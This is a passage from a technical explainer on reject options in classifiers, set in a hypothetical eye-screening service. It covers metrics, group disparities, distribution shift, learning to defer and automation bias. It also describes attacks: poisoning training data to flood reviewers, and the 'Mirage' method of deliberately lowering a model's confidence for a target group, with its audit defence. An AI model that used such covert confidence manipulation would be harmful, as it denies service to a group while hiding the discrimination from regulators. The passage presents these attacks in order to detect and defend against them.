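$$\text{AUGRC} \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e_k}{n}$$

An error on the most confident of 1,000 photographs now adds only twice as much as one in the middle. With a large test set and a loss of 1 for every error, AUGRC depends on just two numbers, the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC, which is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one:

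$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\, a (1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2} (1 - a)^2$$

AUGRC therefore always improves when either the accuracy or the AUROC improves and the other stays the same. AURC doesn't, as three classifiers tested on ten photographs show:

| Classifier | Positions of its errors, from most to least confident | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
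| 2 | 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Classifier 3 makes more errors than classifier 1 and ranks them worse, but its AURC is lower because none of its errors is among its most confident predictions.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six. The rankings were stable when they resampled the test images 500 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On CIFAR-10, one score had better accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC, because a few of its 446 errors were very confident. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly have measured mistakes in the dataset.

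Confident errors arguably deserve a heavier penalty in a safety-critical system, because no realistic threshold would catch them. But much of the extra weight AURC gives them comes from coverage levels near zero, where nobody would run a screening service. If the service accepts 80% of its photographs, errors at positions 1 and 500 both get through and do the same harm.

AURC remains in use. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) rewrites it as a weighted average of the losses, with explicit weights. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on abstention in scientific reasoning, defines and computes it in the usual way.

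### When one operating point tells more

Researchers can use areas to compare scores without knowing what threshold anyone will use. A safety assessor usually knows the threshold, and an area can hide how a classifier performs at it. Classifiers 1 and 2 in the table have the same AUGRC. At 40% coverage, classifier 1 has one error in four accepted answers and classifier 2 has none. At 90% coverage, classifier 1 has one error in nine and classifier 2 has two in nine, so the better choice depends on how many cases the service plans to accept.

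Sometimes no confidence score can reach the required operating point. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested eight small language models on patients with very rare diseases. The models put the right disease first for at most 4.6% of these patients. Suppose a hospital wants to accept the most confident 10% of the diagnoses and have at least half of them right. Even a score that ranked every correct diagnosis above every wrong one would reach only 4.6 / 10 = 46%, so comparing confidence scores would not help and the hospital needs a better model.

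When the assessor knows only a range of plausible coverage levels, Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over that range as a compromise. The test report then has to state the range. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a result on language models and could not tell which range the original AURC covered. In the original, the model got 63% of 300 problems right. A perfect ranking of those answers has an area of about 0.01 if the curve stops at 73.7% coverage, but about 0.08 over the full curve. For one combination of model and dataset, the original conclusion held only over the shorter range.

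The assessor should ask for both selective risk and generalized risk at the chosen threshold. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted cases, which a patient needs to judge how far to trust an accepted answer. Generalized risk counts the same errors as a share of all cases, which the service needs to estimate how many errors to expect among all its patients. If one system accepts 800 of 1,000 cases and makes 28 errors, and another accepts 400 and makes 14, both have a selective risk of 3.5%, but their generalized risks are 2.8% and 1.4%. The second system makes half as many errors only because it answers half as many cases. The screening service also needs separate figures for missed disease and false alarms.

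### Errors by group

Suppose the service tests its software on 1,000 photographs, 100 of them from very short-sighted patients, whose retinas can look unusual. These patients are group B and everyone else is group A.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors with no rejection | 45 (5%) | 30 (30%) | 75 (7.5%) |
| Accepted cases | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Errors among accepted cases | 8 (1.1%) | 20 (40%) | 28 (3.5%) |
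| Errors among rejected cases | 37 of 150 (25%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 47 of 200 (23.5%) |
| Accepted errors as a share of all cases | 0.9% | 20% | 2.8% |

The reject option lowers the overall error rate among accepted cases from 7.5% to 3.5%, but in group B the rate rises from 30% to 40%. The software rejects half of this group, and its answers were right more often on the photographs it rejected than on those it kept. Rejecting half of group B at random would have left about 15 errors instead of 20.

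With the reject option, 20 people in group B get a wrong answer instead of 30, provided the graders read the rejected photographs correctly. But an accepted answer for this group is less reliable than it was when the software answered everything, and a clinic that has been told the error rate is 3.5% will trust it far too much.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data. They chose five datasets in which classifiers were known to rely on misleading cues. One contained chest X-rays labeled for fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead and fail on patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients are the most likely to be undiagnosed. Jones and colleagues trained standard networks, set thresholds on the class probabilities,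 and plotted accuracy against coverage for each group.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results varied:

- On photographs of celebrities labeled by hair color, accuracy in this group fell as coverage fell.
- On the X-rays, online comments and pictures of birds, it rose at some coverage levels and fell at others.
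- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when average coverage fell to 50%, while the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues use the margin to explain why abstaining can help one group and hurt another. The margin is the classifier's confidence in its answer, made negative if the answer is wrong. A threshold of $\tau$ keeps correct answers with margins of at least $\tau$ and wrong answers with margins of $-\tau$ or less. Suppose the margins in one group are normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is right on 93% of the group with no rejection, and on 99% of accepted cases at a threshold of 1. In a group with a mean margin of −0.5 and the same standard deviation, that threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions, raising the threshold steadily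 increases accuracy on accepted cases in a group that starts above 50% and steadily lowers it in one that starts below.

Group B started at 70% accuracy, so this theorem doesn't explain its decline. The X-ray and bird picture examples are closer to Group B's case. Their worst groups also started above 50%, but their margins were skewed toward confident errors.

Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical reference that accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. For the service, this reference would accept about 58 right and 11 wrong answers in group B, an error rate of 16%, compared with the actual rate of 40%. Real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group, so even where abstention raised that group's accuracy, it helped the other groups more.

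Before acting on such a table, the service should check that the difference isn't noise. If the score were useless in group B, a split at least as bad as 20 errors accepted and 10 rejected would still occur about once in forty tests. Auditors who look at many small groups will find some splits like this by chance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) therefore replaces fixed limits on group differences with hypothesis tests suited to each group's size, and identifies groups too small for any conclusion. The service should collect more cases for those groups, since a lack of evidence for a gap doesn't show that a group is safe.

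### Remedies for group differences

Jones and colleagues trained the classifier to minimize the loss on its worst group instead of the average loss. This brought the groups' accuracies closer together before the classifier abstained on any examples, and abstaining then raised accuracy in every group. Small gaps remained on the bird pictures and X-rays. The method requires a group label for every training example, so it can't help a group that nobody has labeled.

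The service could also send every photograph from group B to a grader. It would then accept 750 photographs with 8 errors, an error rate of 1.1%. The 50 extra reviews would cost 50 units and avoid 20 errors, which would cost at least 200 units even if all were false alarms. Short-sighted patients would always wait for a human reading, so the service should check that they don't wait too long.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) proposes a different reason for abstaining. Its classifier groups people with identical recorded features and abstains when the evidence contradicts both "yes for everyone" and "no for everyone", as it does when exactly 50 of 100 people in a group have the target attribute. If a group is very small, the evidence usually can't rule out either answer, and the classifier chooses one that is consistent with the larger groups to which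 these people belong. On three standard datasets, with subjects such as income and reoffending, its predictions were consistent with the data for every group by construction. On the cases it answered, it was more accurate than the standard methods.

O'Neill and Costello want to avoid rejecting minorities merely because they are few. In one of their datasets, 37% of non-white people belonged to groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people, so a rule that rejects small groups would reject non-white people much more often. The software had the opposite problem with group B, where it was too confident. A service can have both problems at once, so it should report coverage as well as errors for each group.

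This solution conflicts with Varshney's rule that cases with rare combinations of features should go to a person. Borrowing an answer from a larger group is reasonable if the small group resembles it, but the service may have no data to show that it does. The method also needs features that each take only a few fixed values, so it doesn't apply directly to photographs.

### What distribution shift breaks

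The bound on the error rate holds only if new patients come from the same distribution as the test cases. Suppose 90% of the accepted photographs are easy, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 5%. The average error rate is 0.95%, just below a limit of 1%. If new clinics raise the hard share to 30%, the average rises to 1.85% and the guarantee no longer applies, even though the threshold and the error rate on each kind of photograph haven't changed. If the service knows the new mix, it can recalculate the error rate.

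A worse failure occurs when the score stops separating right answers from wrong ones, because then no threshold works. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested for this on satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). They kept the weights of 16 image models fixed, most of them pretrained networks, and trained a simple classifier on top of each one for four datasets. Then they degraded the test images with simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise at five severity levels.

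On clean images, rejecting the least confident 10% raised the accuracy of the rest. This gain shrank to zero as the damage became more severe, and for some models rejection slightly lowered accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues also measured the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the value for a perfect ranking of the same answers. It averaged 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 with moderate cloud and 0.201 with the heaviest cloud. With the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 15%, but the models were still confident enough to answer nearly every image.

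Low accuracy explains part of the lost gain. A classifier that is right 15% of the time can reach at most 0.15 / 0.9 = 16.7% accuracy by rejecting a tenth of its cases, however good its score is. The excess AURC also depends partly on accuracy. The negative gains are stronger evidence that the scores failed, because in those cases the models rejected answers that were correct more often than average.

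The usual methods for correcting calibration helped little on cloudy images. Among the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the average calibration error under moderate cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, because the engineers had fitted the temperature on clean images. Ensembles helped somewhat under moderate cloud, but they made one model's calibration worse at the highest severity. A Gaussian process, a type of classifier that can become less certain far from its training data, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

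These distortions were artificial, and Lehmann and colleagues never retrained the full networks, which might have changed the result. But Rabanser and Papernot got a similar result with a real shift, using tissue images from a new hospital. Gogulapati's guarantee on CIFAR-10 comes from test images that resembled the calibration images, but Gogulapati warns that uncertainty estimates can degrade sharply under shift.

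Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on changes in a network's internal features instead of its confidence. This is a form of novelty detection and has the weaknesses already described. In their experiments, when images were damaged, the features of models pretrained on satellite or aerial images changed less than those of other models, even though the models lost just as much information about the right answer. A detector based on feature changes could therefore miss some of the damage.

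### Signs of failure after release

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) studies classifiers for malicious software, where the data change continually. It describes a model's own confidence as the only signal of decision quality after release. The screening service has more information because it can record why it rejected each case and check some of the answers it accepted.

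The reject rate is the easiest sign to watch. If the service normally rejects 200 of 1,000 photographs a day and only chance is at work, the number should fall between about 175 and 225 on 19 days out of 20. A rise to 260 might mean a dirty lens or a new group of patients. A fall to 140 also needs an explanation, because the software may be giving high confidence scores to photographs it should reject. The service should compare each week with the period just after release as well as with the previous week, because a slow drift may be too small to notice from one week to the next.

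A steady reject rate doesn't show that the system is working. The satellite models answered nearly everything while their accuracy collapsed. The rate can also stay steady because two changes cancel out. Suppose the service usually rejects 180 photographs as ambiguous and 20 as unfamiliar. If one clinic's camera develops a fault in the same week that an easier group of patients joins, the numbers might become 150 and 50. The total is still 200, but the shift in reasons shows that something has changed, and a breakdown by clinic would show where.

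Monitoring scores alone cannot replace checking answers. Jiang and colleagues prove a related limit, that two situations can have the same scores and overall accuracy but differ in which confidence signal is better. Only labels can distinguish these situations, so the service still needs its random audit of accepted photographs.

Such an audit is slow when errors are rare. Suppose the software normally misses disease in 0.25% of accepted photographs, and graders check 50 accepted photographs a day. Over 20 working days they check 1,000 and expect to find 2.5 misses. If the service raises an alarm at seven or more misses, it raises a false alarm in about 1.4% of these periods. If the true miss rate rises to 1%, it raises an alarm about 87% of the time. By the end of the 20 days, the software has missed about 160 diseased eyes, compared with 40 in a normal period.

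The service can do better by auditing most heavily where it expects the most errors. If a new clinic sends 40 photographs a day that the software would accept, graders could read all of them at first. After eight days they would have read 320, enough to support a 1% limit on the error rate for that clinic's accepted photographs if they found no errors. The same approach suits a new camera or software version. If an audit finds too many errors, the service should send all photographs from the affected source to graders until it has set new thresholds and tested them on fresh cases, so it needs spare grading capacity.

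### Inputs altered to gain acceptance

Some people may also benefit from deliberately interfering with the system. A clinic that earns a fee for every completed screening might retake a doubtful photograph until the software accepts it. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of acceptance, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will be accepted. To counter this, the service can keep every attempt and base its decision on all of them. It shouldn't ban retakes, because a second photograph is often the best response to a blurred one.

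*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models people who can either improve or merely appear to improve, such as students preparing for a series of exams. At each stage, a classifier can promote a person, demote them, or abstain and leave them where they are. It abstains with probability $4\eta(1 - \eta)$, where $\eta$ is the probability it gives that the person is qualified. A person with $\eta = 0.5$ never gets a decision, while one with $\eta = 0.9$ is promoted 58% of the time, demoted 6% and left in place 36%.

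Cheating is easier than improving at any single stage, but some of the improvement carries over to the next stage, while cheating has to be repeated each time. Huang and colleagues show that if the stages become harder in small enough steps, a person who only improves can do better in the long run than one who only cheats. The result is theoretical and depends on repeated assessment, so it fits exams or a career better than a single eye test. It suggests that a designer can sometimes reduce manipulation by choosing thresholds that make improving the better strategy.

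### Flooding the reviewers

An attacker may instead want the system to reject as many cases as possible, so that real patients wait behind needless referrals. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Lorenz and others in which an outsider corrupts the training data so that many inputs trigger the fallback. The classifier makes no extra errors on the cases it accepts, so a test of selective risk alone would not reveal the attack.

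The service can accept photographs only from known clinics, limit how many unreadable ones each clinic may send, and keep a separate queue for each source so that a backlog from one doesn't delay the rest. It should also check who supplied its training data. These measures can't distinguish an attack from a broken camera with certainty. A strict limit on a clinic would harm its patients in either case, so somebody should call the clinic before cutting it off.

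### An operator who abstains to deny service

The operator can also misuse the reject option. Rabanser and colleagues consider a lender that wants to avoid a group of applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for that group, labels the applicants "uncertain", and sends them into a long review that many will abandon. Regulators see few refusals, and the model's accuracy looks normal.

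Their demonstration, called Mirage, trains the model as usual on everyone outside the target group. For people inside it, training pushes the class probabilities toward an even split with a small bonus $\varepsilon$ for the right class. With $C$ classes, the right class gets

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{C}$$

With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the confidence is 0.6. The predicted class stays correct, but a system with a threshold of 0.80 rejects the whole group.

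In one experiment, the attack targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the dataset. Accuracy was 91.7% before the attack and 91.8% after it, so testing accuracy would not have revealed it. The expected calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029 because the model was now right far more often than its confidence indicated.

Their defense, Confidential Guardian, tests for this gap. An auditor supplies labeled reference cases, and the operator runs the model on them. The auditor then groups the answers by confidence and checks whether confidence matches accuracy in each group. The operator also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, so the model stays secret and the operator can't invent the confidence scores.

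Checking each confidence level separately is important when the target group is small. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are targets, and the classifier gives them a confidence of 0.60 but is right about 95% of them. They add only 0.007 to the overall calibration error. But if 20 other applicants also have a confidence of 0.60, and their accuracy matches it at 60%, the accuracy at that level is 77.5%. An auditor checking that level would notice the gap of 17.5 points between confidence and accuracy.

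The overall calibration figures in the paper are harder to interpret for very small targets. In a CIFAR-100 experiment that targeted pictures of willows, which made up 1% of the images, the calibration error rose from 0.066 to 0.182. Changing the confidence on 1% of the cases can move this error by at most 0.02, so either the audit images must have contained a larger share of willows or the attack must have changed the model's confidence on other images too. Detection could therefore be harder in practice than this figure suggests.

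The defense also works only if the reference cases include enough people from the target group. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection became less reliable as they removed such people. A failed audit is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish intent, because bad calibration can be an honest mistake. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small credit model, but 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication for a network that estimated age from faces. At that rate, proofs for 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

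The audit also covers only the class probabilities. An operator with a separate novelty filter could label the unwanted group "unfamiliar" and leave the probabilities untouched. To catch this, a regulator would need to see reject rates, recorded reasons, waiting times and final decisions for each group. If the software's withheld answers are right much more often for one group than for others, the operator should have to explain why it rejected those cases.

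## Handing the rejected case to a human operator

The service's original thresholds of 0.01 and 0.90 are based on the unstated assumption that the grader always gets the case right. The 1 unit for a review covers only the grader's time, and the cost model that Hendrickx and colleagues describe likewise assigns the same cost to a rejection whatever the person then decides.

### The cost of a fallible reviewer

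Suppose the grader misses 10% of disease and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy patients. For a patient whose probability of disease is $p$, a review then has an expected cost of

$$1 + 0.10 \times 100p + 0.10 \times 10(1 - p) = 2 + 9p$$

Clearing the patient has an expected cost of $100p$, which is less than the cost of a review when $p < 2/91$, or about 0.022. Flagging has an expected cost of $10(1 - p)$, which is less than the cost of a review when $p > 8/19$, or about 0.42. The range of $p$ in which a case is worth handing over shrinks from 0.01–0.90 to 0.022–0.42.

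On the hard cases that the software rejects, the grader may miss more. If the miss rate there is 40%, a review costs $2 + 39p$ and the band runs from 2/61 to 8/49, or about 0.033 to 0.16. In general, with a miss rate $m$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the two thresholds are

$$\frac{c_r + f c_f}{(1 - m)\,c_m + f c_f} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(1 - f)\,c_f - c_r}{m\,c_m + (1 - f)\,c_f}$$

The upper threshold moves much further than the lower one. A patient with a 60% chance of disease should get an appointment, and a review mainly lets a fallible grader cancel it.

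On the example day of 1,000 photographs, software that never abstained would cost 980 units. With a reject option, the cost depends on the grader and on whether the designer has adjusted the thresholds:

| Grader | Reviews, original thresholds | Cost | Reviews, adjusted thresholds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 200 | 440 | 200 | 440 |
| Misses 10%, false alarms 10% | 200 | 829 | 100 | 811 |
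| Misses 40%, false alarms 10% | 200 | 1,459 | 60 | 917 |

With the weakest grader and the original thresholds, the service's costs are about 50% higher with the reject option than without it. Most of the extra cost comes from the 40 patients with a 40% chance of disease. The software would have flagged all of them, but the grader clears about six who are sick.

The designer therefore has to measure the grader's miss rate and false-alarm rate separately, on rejected photographs and under normal working conditions, rather than rely on overall accuracy on ordinary photographs. About 21 of the 200 patients whose photographs are rejected on the example day are sick. Estimating a miss rate of 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 sick patients, or a week of rejected photographs if every patient later gets a confirmed diagnosis. Measuring five graders separately would take five times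 as long.

### Learning to defer

Two thresholds on $p$ treat the grader as equally skilled at all photographs with the same probability of disease. But a grader might read scars very well and infant eyes badly. The method called learning to defer trains the handover rule on the grader's record of right and wrong answers.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed it in *Predict Responsibly*. Let $s_i = 1$ if the system hands over case $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\hat y_i$ be the software's prediction, $d_i$ the human's decision and $\gamma$ the price of the human's time. The system minimises

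$$\sum_i \Big[ (1 - s_i)\,\ell(y_i, \hat y_i) + s_i\,\ell(y_i, d_i) + s_i\,\gamma \Big]$$

If the human's loss is the same on every case, the last two terms merge into one constant and the objective reduces to that of an ordinary reject option, which is therefore a special case. Madras and colleagues give the example of melanomas without pigment. The software may be bad at detecting them, but if the doctor is even worse, the software should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

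Tests of the idea used records of criminal defendants and hospital patients, with a second classifier standing in for the human. In one test, 30% of this simulated person's answers were flipped for younger defendants or for male patients. The trained rule handed over fewer of those cases and more of the rest. The best combinations of software and simulated person were more accurate than either alone, even though the simulated person was less accurate overall than the software. The set-up was generous, however, because the simulated judge knew whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which revealed part of the answer.

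Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derived the best rule for deferring to a human in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If all errors count equally and the human's time is ignored, the system should hand over a case whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the software. For example, if the software gives its answer a 70% chance of being right, it should defer to a grader who is right on 80% of similar photographs but not to one who is right on 60%.

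They also designed a training loss that leads to this rule. The network gets one extra output for "hand over", and a softmax over all the outputs gives the shares $q$. For a case with true class $y$ and human answer $d$, the loss is

$$L = -\log q_y - \mathbf{1}[d = y]\, \log q_{\text{hand over}}$$

The first term always rewards the network for the right class. The second rewards it for handing over, but only when the human was right. Let $a$ be the human's chance of being right on this kind of input. Mozannar and Sontag show that the loss is lowest when

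$$q_k = \frac{P(k \mid x)}{1 + a}, \qquad q_{\text{hand over}} = \frac{a}{1 + a}$$

All the shares have the same denominator, so picking the largest one amounts to comparing $a$ with the class probabilities. If the class probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30 and the grader is right 80% of the time, the shares are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, and the system hands the case over. If the grader is right 60% of the time, they are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.37, and the system predicts. A loss that leads to this comparison is called consistent. When Mozannar and Sontag tried a multi-class version of the earlier objective, which is not consistent, the network learned never to defer. Its training loss fell towards zero while the human's stayed constant, so handing over never appeared better than predicting.

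The screening service would need their more general version, which accepts any set of costs. For a sick patient whom the grader would miss, clearing the patient costs 100, flagging them costs 0 and handing the case to the grader costs 101. To calculate these costs, the service needs photographs with both a confirmed diagnosis and the grader's reading.

A simpler alternative to joint training is to train one model to classify and another to predict whether the human will be right, then compare their confidence. On CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes perfectly and guessed the rest, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy from 2,000 training images, compared with 62.3% for the two separate models. With the full training set and experts of varying skill, joint training's advantage averaged about 1 percentage point. A service with plenty of data could reasonably start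 with two separate models, which it can also update separately when a grader leaves.

The test has to cover the software and the human together. In a simulation with tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged posts in African-American English than other posts. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the simulated expert alone, but 0.45 when the separate-models method combined them.

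### Few labels, several reviewers and changing skill

Human readings are expensive, so most training cases will have a diagnosis but no grader's answer. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on 5,000 images that people had labelled to predict when a person would be wrong, then used its predictions in place of human labels for 50,000 images that had only a true class. The resulting system was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.1% for two separate models and 95.2% for an average annotator working alone. But it handed over 48% of the images, while the separate models handed over only 21%. The training objective did not account for people's time, and a service that pays its graders might well prefer the separate models.

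*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes more recent work on the same problem. One method, by Nguyen and others, estimates the missing human answers during training and limits each person's workload. Another, by Tailor and others, infers a handover rule for a new person from a small set of their answers. The paper itself proposes using conformal prediction to choose among several experts without training a handover rule, which would suit a service whose graders change often.

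With several graders, the system must also decide who gets the case. The obvious extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives each person an extra output in the same softmax. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) reports that this causes training problems with both simulated experts and real annotators. A separate yes-or-no estimate of whether each person will be right works better as the pool grows, because adding one person doesn't change the estimates for the others. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who vary while the system is in use.

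Skill also changes within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If the service's graders cleared healthy patients at those rates and missed 10% of disease, the band worth handing over would narrow from 0.030–0.40 in the early morning to 0.041–0.36 in the late morning.

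Mou and colleagues built a system that learns such patterns and also tracks whether the person's recent answers were right. They tested it with a simulated radiologist, based on a study in which trainees got worse over each working day, recovered partly after a midday break, and recovered less towards the end of the week. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the combined system's average score for detecting findings on chest X-rays rose from 0.79 to 0.84. They exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of that gain is weak evidence of what would happen in a real hospital. They also replayed the answers of three people who had labelled CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain could be due to chance.

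Most of the benefit came from knowing the time of day. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback on the simulated annotators' recent answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when an annotator departed from their usual pattern. A service could probably get much of the gain from a timetable, without keeping a running score for each annotator. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such scores to monitor staff.

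A more basic objection to letting the software take over when the grader gets tired is that it removes human review for reasons unrelated to the patient. An emergency department may have no alternative, but a retinal photograph can usually wait until the grader has rested.

### How people act on handed-over cases

Most of this research simulates the human or reuses answers that people gave while working alone. It assumes that people would give the same answers if a machine had passed them the cases, but two experiments indicate that they would not.

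In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs on which the software had deferred, chosen so that its guess was right on exactly half. Each photograph came with no message, a note that the software had deferred, the software's guess, or both the note and the guess.

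People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, but they didn't measure this. Showing the software's guess lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. When the software was wrong, people who saw only its guess were right 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

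Showing the guess did harm because, compared with no message, it raised accuracy by only 5.1 points where the software was right but lowered it by 8.7 points where the software was wrong. People already agreed with most of the correct guesses, so seeing them helped little. If those two effects stayed constant, the software would have to be right on 8.7 / 13.8 = 63% of the deferred photographs for showing the guess to break even. It was right on 57.7% of all the test photographs on which it deferred.

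Overall accuracy is the wrong basis for deciding whether to show the grader the classifier's guess. In the screening service, the more probable class is "no disease" for all 200 rejected photographs. That guess is right for 179 of them, which makes showing it look safe, but in the other 21 cases it would present a sick patient to the grader as healthy.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes the second experiment, in which 259 clinicians read written cases of patients in hospital with acute breathing failure. They decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination. They did three cases without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians saw every prediction. The other half saw only the good predictions, with the bad ones replaced by a message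 that the model "defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so about nine in ten of the hidden ones were wrong.

These are the results for the decisions where the prediction was bad:

| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Bad prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatments among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
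| Missed treatments among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The middle column shows automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's answer even when it is wrong. Withholding the prediction brought needless treatments back to normal, but clinicians still missed about as many sick patients as when they saw the wrong answer. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the abstention to mean the condition was absent, or thought more readily of the conditions still on the screen. Everyone in this group had to confirm before starting that an abstention did not indicate whether the condition was present, so an instruction alone didn't prevent the effect.

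The increase in misses was concentrated among the 181 participants who had never used such an AI tool in practice. In the abstention group, their miss rate rose by 13 points, compared with 2 for experienced users. Experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity may not be the cause. All participants did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the change, and the confidence intervals are wide. Participants also spent only about two minutes on each case, with no real patient at risk.

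If the same 11-point rise applied to a grader who normally misses 10% of disease, the highest chance of disease at which a case should be handed over would fall from 42% to 27%. The service should then flag patients with a 40% chance of disease without a review.

In both experiments, people did worse when they saw a wrong guess. The results differ on whether announcing the abstention helps, which may be because the tasks differed. Bondi's participants answered one question per photograph, so an abstention left them with no prediction. Jabbour's clinicians saw some predictions for a patient and not others. A service that checks for only one eye disease is closer to Bondi's experiment, and one that reports on several diseases at once is closer to Jabbour's.

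People don't always follow the machine. Bondi and colleagues cite a study of a child-maltreatment hotline by De-Arteaga and others, in which staff recognised many of the risk tool's mistakes.

Long use of AI may also weaken the skill that a handover depends on. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish endoscopy centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop. A reject option creates a further risk because graders stop seeing the ordinary photographs they compare unusual ones with. The random audit of accepted photographs, which the service needs anyway,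 would let graders keep seeing some ordinary ones.

### Choices in the handover

The evidence favours hiding the software's guess until the grader has recorded an answer. The service can still use the guess afterwards. Suppose the software gives a 40% chance of disease and a grader with error rates of 10% reports none. If their errors are independent, the chance of disease is now

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9} = 0.069$$

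The expected loss is 6.9 units for clearing this patient, 9.3 for flagging them and 2.6 for sending the case to a second grader with the same error rates, so a second grader should read it. For a patient whose initial chance of disease was 5%, the chance after the first reading is 0.6%, and the service can clear them. Graders looking at the same faint picture tend to make the same mistake, so the benefit of a second reading is smaller than calculated here.

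It is less clear whether the message should state the reason for the rejection, because neither experiment tested this. With a reason such as "unfamiliar camera", the grader knows what to check and gets no hint of the diagnosis, whereas "disease cannot be ruled out" does give a hint. The message could also counter the tendency to read an abstention as good news by adding that about 10% of rejected patients turn out to be sick, compared with 6% of all patients. This is only a guess, so the service should test different wordings on photographs with known diagnoses. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% takes about 200 readings of diseased eyes for each wording, and somewhat more if a few graders do all the reading.

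The time limit should depend on the disease, so the service can ask eye specialists how long a patient with a doubtful photograph can safely wait. It can then set two deadlines within that period. The case moves to another grader at the first deadline, and the system has to act without a grader at the second.

If a rejected case runs out of time before an operator reviews it, booking an appointment is a safer default than clearing the patient. For a patient with a 5% chance of disease, clearing has a lower expected loss than flagging (5 units against 9.5), but only if the service can trust $p$. That probability means little for an unfamiliar photograph, and a wrong clearance carries ten times the loss of a needless appointment. Clearing by default would also let the service neglect its queue, because the backlog would disappear without review, while extra appointments would make the staffing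 problem visible. If four of the 200 cases a day ran out of time, booking appointments for them would add a loss of at most 40 units.

### What the EU AI Act asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

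- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
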